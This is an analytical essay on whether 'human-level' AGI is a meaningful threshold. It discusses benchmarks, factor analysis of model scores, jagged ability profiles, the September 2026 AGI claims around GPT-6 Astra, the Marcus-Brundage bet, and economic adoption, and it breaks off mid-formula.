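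Chollet thinks that a measure of learning efficiency, like his, has to start from human tasks. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because engineers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because she must have learned it with abilities that also work on other things. We can't make that inference about a machine built for chess. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

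On his measure, a system practises a task, and an examiner then tests it on situations it has not seen. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilful is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure does not adjust for prior knowledge, so knowledge a programmer put in counts as much as knowledge the agent acquired.

To make comparisons with people fair, Chollet would have tests assume only the knowledge that infants seem to be born with: an understanding that objects persist and that agents have goals, and a basic sense of number and geometry. He based his ARC puzzles on this list, though he concedes that psychologists have not settled exactly what belongs on it. Adjusting for prior knowledge is especially difficult with language models, because they have read so much that an examiner can rarely be sure how new a puzzle is to them. Even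 a perfect adjustment would not produce a threshold, because Chollet regards general intelligence as a spectrum and sees no reason why machines could not learn more efficiently than people.

He nevertheless calls a human frame of reference "necessary", because the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly defend the human standard because people are the only known example of general intelligence. This is the best argument for keeping the standard. We know that the breadth of a human mind is possible, and we know from experience what someone with it can do. An employer couldn't work out what a system can do from a universal intelligence score of 0.3.

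LeCun and his co-authors object that this reasoning is circular because it defines generality by what people can do and then declares people general. They would rather judge machines by how fast they learn useful tasks. They are right about the word "general", but a standard based on human abilities can still be useful. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers owned horses and wanted to know how many an engine would replace. Horses varied, so he chose a figure, and it worked because his customers only needed to compare how fast an engine and a horse could do work. People do many kinds of work, and a single figure for mathematicians, dermatologists and interpreters would not tell an employer which of them a machine could replace.

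## Do machine abilities reach human level together?

A single figure would be more useful to an employer if machine abilities improved together. If any machine that matched a mathematician also matched a dermatologist and an interpreter, a test of one ability would be enough to judge all three, and a single threshold at human level would make sense. People's abilities are correlated to some extent. Researchers have begun to test whether the same is true of machines by applying the statistics of human intelligence testing to AI models.

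### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained why people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. To measure g, psychologists give many people the same set of tests and find the weighted total that accounts for the most variation in their scores. With ten tests, this total would account for only about a tenth of the variation if the tests were unrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. In practice it usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Totals from independently designed sets of tests agree closely, and they predict how well people do in education and at work.

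Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities. Any two tests will share some of these, so scores will correlate even if no general ability exists. Others think abilities help one another develop. For example, a large vocabulary helps a child read, and reading enlarges her vocabulary. All three accounts predict positive correlations, so finding them does not show which account is right.

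### The general factor across AI models

David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, treated AI models as test-takers and collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because older models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on the older ones. His main analysis therefore used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

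One weighted total of the test scores captured 90 per cent of the variation between models, far more than in people. Part of this reflects progress, since later models are better at everything. To remove that trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each test by release date and analysed how far each model stood above or below it. The share fell to 77 per cent, so a model that is good for its date at one of these tests is usually good for its date at the others. He also cites a study by Ilić and Gignac, which found a share of 66 per cent across 591 models.

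The "rise and fall" of the title refers to changes over time. On four of the tests, leaving out graduate science, Krakauer got these results for models from successive periods:

| Models released | Number of models | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

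With graduate science included, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two middle periods. Krakauer's explanation is that developers all began by training bigger models on more text, but later some built models that reason at length before answering and others trained theirs specially for programming.

That may be right, but the evidence is limited. Each of the middle periods has only seven or eight models. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to test for a second factor, and no second factor passed his significance test in any of the larger groups. Saturation could also be the cause. Once most models score above 90 per cent on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, so correlations can weaken even if no developer has specialised.

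Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed it from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But removing the general factor produces negative correlations by itself, because a model that does better on one test than its total predicts must do worse than predicted on some of the others. With five tests of equal weight, the average remaining correlation is about −0.25 even if no trade-off exists. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two clusters of skill beneath the general factor.

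### Why correlated scores can hide a missing ability

Even a perfect general factor would not show that abilities reach human level together. Suppose three models and a typical person take two tests (the numbers are invented):

| | Mathematics | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 1 |
| Model B | 94 | 3 |
| Model C | 98 | 5 |
| Typical person | 50 | 50 |

Across the three models, mathematics and memory scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor accounts for all of the variation. Yet every model is far above the person at mathematics and far below her at memory. Factor analysis compares the models with one another, not with people. It also cannot detect an ability that all the models lack, because a test on which every model scores zero has no differences to correlate and drops out of the analysis.

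A correlation across models also does not show that any one model has a single ability behind its scores. Cities with more dentists have more bakeries, because both increase with population. Likewise, a developer with more computing power and data will produce a model that does better on many tests, whether or not the same ability underlies them. To show a shared ability, a researcher would have to change one model, for instance by training it only on mathematics, and see whether its other abilities changed too. Ilić and Gignac were cautious for a related reason. They concluded that benchmark scores justify describing models in terms of achievement, and found little evidence of reasoning that does not depend on acquired knowledge.

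### Ten abilities scored against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* makes the comparison with people that factor analysis leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, which places g at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities below those. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total, so a machine that matched a well-educated adult on everything would score 100 per cent. They scored two of OpenAI's models, and each ability is out of 10:

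| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Researchers call a machine's profile jagged when it is well above human level on some tasks and below it on others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store new long-term memories. In a typical test of that ability, the machine must summarise the ending of a draft novel it was shown the day before. Both models also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which accounts for 4 of the 10 points for retrieval.

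Developers can work around these gaps with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't form memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and one that misremembers facts can search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues object that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of such aids, comparing a test of a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. A workaround that gets the job done is as good to an employer as the ability it replaces, but it can hide the weaknesses that matter to someone who wants to know when machines will match people across the full range of abilities.

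Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge an obvious flaw in the total score. A machine could score 90 per cent and still have no long-term memory, like a person with amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for every ability. Aguilera Briones likewise reads the definition as requiring a match on every ability, so a machine without memory would fall short however good it was at mathematics.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to build this requirement into the score. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses more than the geometric or harmonic mean does. For scores of 100 and 4, the ordinary average is 52, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 20, and the harmonic mean is about 8. Fourati averaged the results across the whole range of means from ordinary to harmonic. On this measure GPT-5 scored 24 per cent, compared with 58 on the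 ordinary average (a point above the published total), and GPT-4 scored 7, compared with 27.

Fourati's direction is sensible, but his exact numbers mean little. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved that figure without any change in GPT-5 itself.

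The profile is also out of date. In August 2026 the definition's official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for machine ability from the old scores.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a more careful way to draw such a profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

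To evaluate a system, examiners first test it on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. This puts every faculty on the same scale. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* don't quite do that, because a grader decides whether the machine has managed each kind of task.

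DeepMind treats a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. It would match at least half on each faculty, but far fewer people on all ten at once. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which would give a general factor about as strong as the one in people. A machine exactly at the median on all ten would then equal or beat only about one person in 11 on every faculty. General ability makes people's profiles more even than chance would, but only about one person in 11 would meet the standard.

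So far, the framework's only published profiles are three hypothetical ones, and DeepMind does not think existing benchmarks are good enough to profile a real system reliably. Good tests are most lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so DeepMind launched a public competition to build them. Access to tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. DeepMind requires, at a minimum, that the people compared with the system have the same tools.

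### A recent model's profile

Until someone runs such an evaluation, the best evidence about current systems comes from separate benchmarks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
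| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 41.4% |

The scores vary widely, but they don't measure distance from human level. Each score is the share of tasks solved on one benchmark, and the designers chose very different tasks. Most educated adults could not solve a single FrontierMath problem, but many use computers all day. Nobody has expert knowledge of every subject in Humanity's Last Exam, so 57 per cent there may be further above human level than 73 per cent on OSWorld. To place the four scores on a common scale, we would need to know how people do on the same tasks with the same tools and time.

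Which ability is improving fastest depends on how improvement is measured. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 per cent on FrontierMath and 22.4 per cent on a test of scientific work. Astra scored 64.6 per cent on the science test, a gain of 42 points, compared with a gain of 15 in mathematics. However, mathematics improved far more in its failure rate, which fell to a seventh of what it had been, while the failure rate on the science test fell to a little less than half.

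OpenAI has since replaced the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new version as a standard for professional work, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives some of the company's figures. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional assignments, and 6.2 points higher on OpenAI's own test of longer projects. It also scored 62.5 per cent on a spreadsheet analysis test that counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in all five attempts. A model with a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on a single attempt would score about the same, so this figure isn't comparable with the others either.

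The unevenness is also visible without benchmarks. In late November Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In the same newsletter he called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, though he also quoted Hendrycks praising the prose of Google's new model, Gemini Neon. Judges can check a proof, but they don't agree on what counts as human-level writing.

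### How far apart the crossings could be

Suppose a machine has seven abilities. The weakest is at a sixteenth of human level, each of the others is twice the one below it, and the strongest is at four times human level. All of them double every year.

| Year | Weakest ability | Strongest ability | Abilities at or above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 4 | 3 of 7 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 8 | 4 of 7 |
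| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 5 of 7 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 32 | 6 of 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 7 of 7 |

The last ability reaches human level after four years, when the first is at 64 times human level. The first reached human level two years before the table begins, so the crossings span six years. Even though all the abilities improve at the same rate throughout, no year stands out as the one in which the machine became human-level. Under a strict definition of AGI, the machine would qualify in year 4, but by then six of its seven abilities would already be at least twice human level.

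Faster progress shortens the time between the first ability reaching human level and the last, but it doesn't make the abilities more even. If abilities doubled every month, all seven would reach human level within six months of each other. A forecaster might reasonably treat that as one event, even though the strongest ability would be 64 times human level by the time the weakest caught up.

Real abilities grow at different rates. If the weakest ability in the example took two years to double, it would reach human level after eight years, when the strongest would be at 1,024 times human level. For many abilities, though, "twice as good" has no clear meaning. Developers can also work on whatever is weakest, which would narrow the gap. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero,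 so an ability that is far behind will not necessarily catch up.

### Do gains in mathematics carry over to other work?

The gap would close much sooner if getting better at one thing made a machine better at learning everything else. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that skills transfer this way, and in November 2026 he began with an analogy on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A country that trained its students only in mathematics and gave the best of them its most important jobs might do quite well, but one that tried to get rich by selling mathematical advice would not, because there is little demand for it and skill in mathematics does not help enough in other trades.

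The analogy separates selecting people for their ability from improving that ability through training. In the first country, mathematics mainly serves as a test that finds people who are good at learning hard things. We would expect this from g, but it does not mean that studying mathematics makes anyone a better surgeon. AI developers train their models as well as select them, so the important question is whether training in one area improves a model's performance in others.

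Hanson thinks the answer depends on how many dimensions intelligence has. General intelligence might consist of a few powerful ways of learning to learn, or of a very large collection of particular skills. He says this was one of his main disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky years ago. He bets that cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware, which applies the same inherited skills faster and more reliably, rather than a few general tricks that others lack. On this view, AI could improve explosively at mathematics and coding without learning most other jobs much faster. He notes that many people think AI has improved quickly in those two fields because computers can easily check the results, unlike those of most work.

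On the opposing view, a machine that is very good at solving hard problems is also good at working out what a new task requires. It would then need little practice in each occupation and would gain its missing skills in quick succession. There is some evidence for this. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. According to AGI Society, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praised the model's greatly improved ability to learn.

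This counts against the idea that recent models have gained nothing beyond mathematics and coding. It is weaker evidence about jobs, because a game responds at once to every move, while a manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was good. The general factor across models is also weak evidence, since developers usually improve many parts of a model's training together.

A better test would be to teach an unrelated job, such as handling insurance claims, to two versions of the same model, one with much more training in mathematics and coding. The version with the extra training should need far fewer examples to reach the standard of an experienced clerk if learning to learn transfers, but about the same number if Hanson is right.

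## Can anyone tell when the threshold has been crossed?

Companies can announce AGI without waiting for such a test. In September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives did so three days apart. Everyone who argued about it afterwards could see the same published results but still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended his briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). But OpenAI made no official declaration of AGI (Bauschard, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, 2026), and Brockman said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide"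 (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

Brockman had been more precise in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI's founders once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, but he could not say which, even though he knows far more about these models than any outsider.

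Journalists also reported OpenAI's definition of AGI differently. The company's charter says "most" economically valuable work, but Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI had once required all of it. The Next Web reported the definition as systems generally smarter than humans. A machine could do most economically valuable work years before it could do all of it.

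On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company built OpenAI's data centre there, and Nvidia sold the chips for it (The Next Web, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, but that doesn't make his claim false.

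Huang's earlier statements are a better reason for doubt. TechSpot reports that he had already claimed AGI in March, citing the success of the AI agent OpenClaw. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra. On an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he said that AGI had already been achieved "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* adds that he preferred to ask whether AI was doing useful work and "generating profitable tokens" (tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for).

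The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, examined both men's claims a week after the release. Neither man had given a definition or a test, so the society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. Many had never been tried on the model. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Other tests would need a robot, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, or take months, such as enrolling at a university and earning a degree.

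The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra to formalise and check it. A company's systems may together have all the abilities that a definition of AGI requires, even if no single system has them all.

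### Two scores on one test

The best evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

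| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What Astra keeps between requests | Notes it has chosen to write | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed |
| Same conditions for every company's model? | Yes | No, it uses features OpenAI designed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

A game takes many moves, so what carries over between requests matters a great deal. With the standard harness, a model is like a chess player who has to leave the room after each move and forgets her plans. She can leave herself a note, but she has to guess what she will need to know. The Provider Adapter lets her stay at the board. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level with the adapter, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness.

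There is a reasonable case for each score. People who play these games keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the adapter gives Astra something that people already have. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI gave the higher score when it announced that Astra "saturates" the test. By the lower score, Astra is still well short of people, who can solve all of the games.

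With the adapter, Astra also learned from less experience than people did, using about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving out the people who gave up probably made the baseline harder to beat, which makes the result more impressive. People were probably cheaper, however, since Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost enough to pay human testers for more than a thousand attempts at a game.

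ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and when it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. A system that can't learn the test's games lacks something people have. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, so a system that learns them may still fail at other things.

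OpenAI could complain that no result will ever count if the testers respond to each success with a harder test. ARC Prize can answer that it announced this limit in advance and that the series was always meant to measure the remaining gap between machines and people. On that approach, AGI arrives when nobody can devise a fair test of learning that people pass and machines fail. Researchers would have to search for such a test for some time before concluding that none existed, so they could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

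Tests can make a subject look more or less intelligent than it is. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to nonverbal cues from people. A test-taker can also seem stupid only because the procedure is unfamiliar. Astra's lower score may understate its ability because the harness makes it forget, and its higher score may lead people to expect too much of it outside games. One expert told Information Age that she didn't believe Astra was AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject both Brockman's confidence and a confident denial.

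### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus replied to Huang within hours. He said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had a test of his own to offer. In December 2024 he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe three levels of difficulty:

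| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow the plot of a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published proofs into a form that software can check |

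If AI manages eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics. Developers may adapt a system to a task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. Marcus and Brundage therefore settled many things that Brockman and Huang left open, including who decides and how much help the machine may have.

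The tasks are a strange measure of human level. A machine that completed every task in the first two rows would have six and still need two from the last row. The easiest of those is probably checking proofs, since Astra has already formalised a very difficult proof. The bet could then depend on whether the judges think a machine has written a prize-worthy book or screenplay, or made a Nobel-worthy discovery. Hardly anyone could do any of these. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester also points out that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

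Marcus and Brundage claim less for their test than this objection suggests. They agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they do not say that a machine that succeeded on only seven would lack it. Failing their test would therefore prove little, and so would passing ARC-AGI-3. A machine could do both, and the results would not show whether it was AGI.

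Astra may well be such a machine. According to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus thought Astra met only one or two of his ten criteria. That summary is anonymous, so it is weak evidence even of what Marcus thinks. The panel's own verdict is not due until after 2027.

### Claims since September

By the end of the year OpenAI was making larger claims, although nobody had settled the earlier one. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", as a chess computer had done in 1997. Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found them mostly negative. He thought the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what a user wanted, which an ordinary assistant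 does every day.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in Abu Dhabi that AI had mostly been less intelligent than the best scientists at the start of 2026 but was now mostly more intelligent. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* notes that he gave no specific evidence. In December he predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*.

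If Altman is right, machines went from below the best scientists to above them within a year, so observers had little time to agree that they were roughly human-level before the claims moved past human level. But Altman and Mowshowitz were describing models from the same company at about the same time, and they give opposite impressions of whether those models match people, as we should expect when models have a jagged profile.

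### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to define the threshold clearly, because valuable rights depended on it. Under their original 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property, according to the newsletter *Why there is no AGI*. OpenAI therefore stood to benefit from its own board's decision. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from a particular verdict, though that doesn't make the definition false.

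The reported figure of $100 billion in profit would have largely solved this problem, because accountants can check profits. But it would also have made the clause a measure of OpenAI's business. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to choose among definitions that everyone else disagrees about.

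On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly removed the AGI clause from their agreement and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that he believed AGI was finally out of the agreement, and Brockman did not correct him. Four months after the change, Brockman could say that AGI had arrived without anyone asking what it meant for Microsoft. Altman had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025.

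The companies may also have made the change because investors and customers like to know how long a partnership will last. A contract also needs more precision than ordinary speech. Courts enforce vague terms such as "reasonable care", but they have many earlier cases to guide them and none for AGI. Even so, the two companies had full access to the technology, skilled lawyers and seven years to find a workable test, and they settled on a fixed date instead.

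### How wording changes a forecast

Forecasters have to decide what they are predicting before anyone can check whether they were right. The older expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, asked AI researchers about two milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
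| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The researchers expect full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence, but it should come no later. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Both definitions concern what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap. Perhaps people asked about tasks think of things machines already do well, while people asked about occupations picture a surgeon or a teacher and everything that could go wrong.

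Ignorance of later progress can't explain the gap either, because members of the same profession answered both questions in the same survey. A more careful definition might not have helped, since both definitions are already fairly clear. A forecaster who wants to know what researchers expect should ask about the same event in several ways and see whether the answers agree.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when AGI will arrive, each with its own criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The other question requires the system to get through a two-hour interrogation by experts, assemble a model car, answer questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. Forecasters have put the second milestone several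 years after the first, which makes sense because it is harder. But a headline could give either date as Metaculus's forecast for AGI.

Forecasts about Marcus's tasks vary in the same way. Soon after the bet, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 17 per cent chance to Brundage, who needed AI to manage eight tasks by the end of 2027. On related questions, they gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030, and a 99 per cent chance that it would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. These forecasts are consistent, but whether forecasters seem to agree with Marcus or Brundage depends on which question one looks at.

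Marcus forecast in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Observers can check a forecast like that against a known list, even if they argue about individual tasks. They can check a forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year only if the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

### Do vague borders matter?

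Bauschard replies that an era can begin without a sharp line. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones but marked the start of the smartphone era, and people might one day look back on Astra in the same way. Many useful words have vague boundaries. Parents and doctors have no trouble using the word "tall," though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes tall. Irving makes a similar point by comparing AGI to a distant destination.

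This is a sound reply to anyone who demands an exact date. If people disagreed only about whether AGI came with Astra or with one of the models just before or after it, the concept would be precise enough for most forecasts, and historians could accept the uncertainty. Brockman's remark about three models suggests that the uncertainty is about that large.

But other people who know the field well disagree much more. Musser observes that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions and still lack essential faculties by others. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less.

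Goertzel's description sounds close to human-level performance on the work he gave it, while Bach's standard is well above human level. They would not change their minds if Astra's scores rose by a few points, because they are looking for different things. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art. People who agree about every fact can still disagree about whether something is art, because calling it art also judges its worth. Similarly, after a 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, researchers largely agreed about what the model could do but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

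If the threshold were only vague, there would still be clear cases on either side, just as some children are clearly tall and others clearly short. But critics and enthusiasts cannot agree even on whether Astra is a borderline case. They could agree on whether it had crossed a narrower threshold, such as a particular score on ARC-AGI-3 with a particular harness, if they chose the harness before seeing the results.

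## Does the economy change when machines reach human level?

If the economy changed sharply when AI reached human level, the change would show up in output, pay and jobs, and nobody would need to settle what AGI means. Some computer scientists expect no such change. They think that if a company announced AGI tomorrow, by any definition, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently the next day. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which obviously worked when it was first tested and was used to destroy two cities within a month.

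### The delay between invention and use

Their main reason is that an ability has no economic effect until people use it. Before a hospital can rely on a machine to read scans, it needs a product that works with its records, staff who know when to overrule the machine, and clear rules about who is liable if it misses a tumour. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy for similar reasons. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 per cent a year, which changed people's lives because it continued for decades.

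These sceptics also expect that when machines can do a task cheaply, it will lose much of its economic value and people will move to work that machines can't do yet.

They also distinguish capability from power. A machine that could run a bank doesn't control one until somebody puts it in charge, so people can still decide how much machines control after the machines reach human level. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden transfer of economic power, though it assumes that machines will control only what people choose to give them.

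Defenders of the threshold can reply that much of the delay comes from how unlike employees today's machines are, since a firm has to redesign its work around what they can and can't do. But a machine with all the abilities of an office worker could join a team as a new recruit does, by reading the files and asking colleagues questions, and firms already know how to use new recruits. The delay could therefore shrink suddenly once a machine had every ability a job required.

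That is plausible, but the threshold differs between jobs. A machine that forgets last week's meetings can't replace a project manager but might make a good translator, so some jobs could reach their threshold years before others. The delay also depends on who is adopting the technology. Hospitals would still need rules about liability, but AI companies can use their own models without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic's research had already sped up by the autumn of 2026.

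### Bottleneck tasks

Even if firms adopted machines immediately, the tasks left to people would limit the gain, as they do in AI research. Economists call these bottleneck tasks. Suppose machines take over a share p of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and do it s times as fast as people. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

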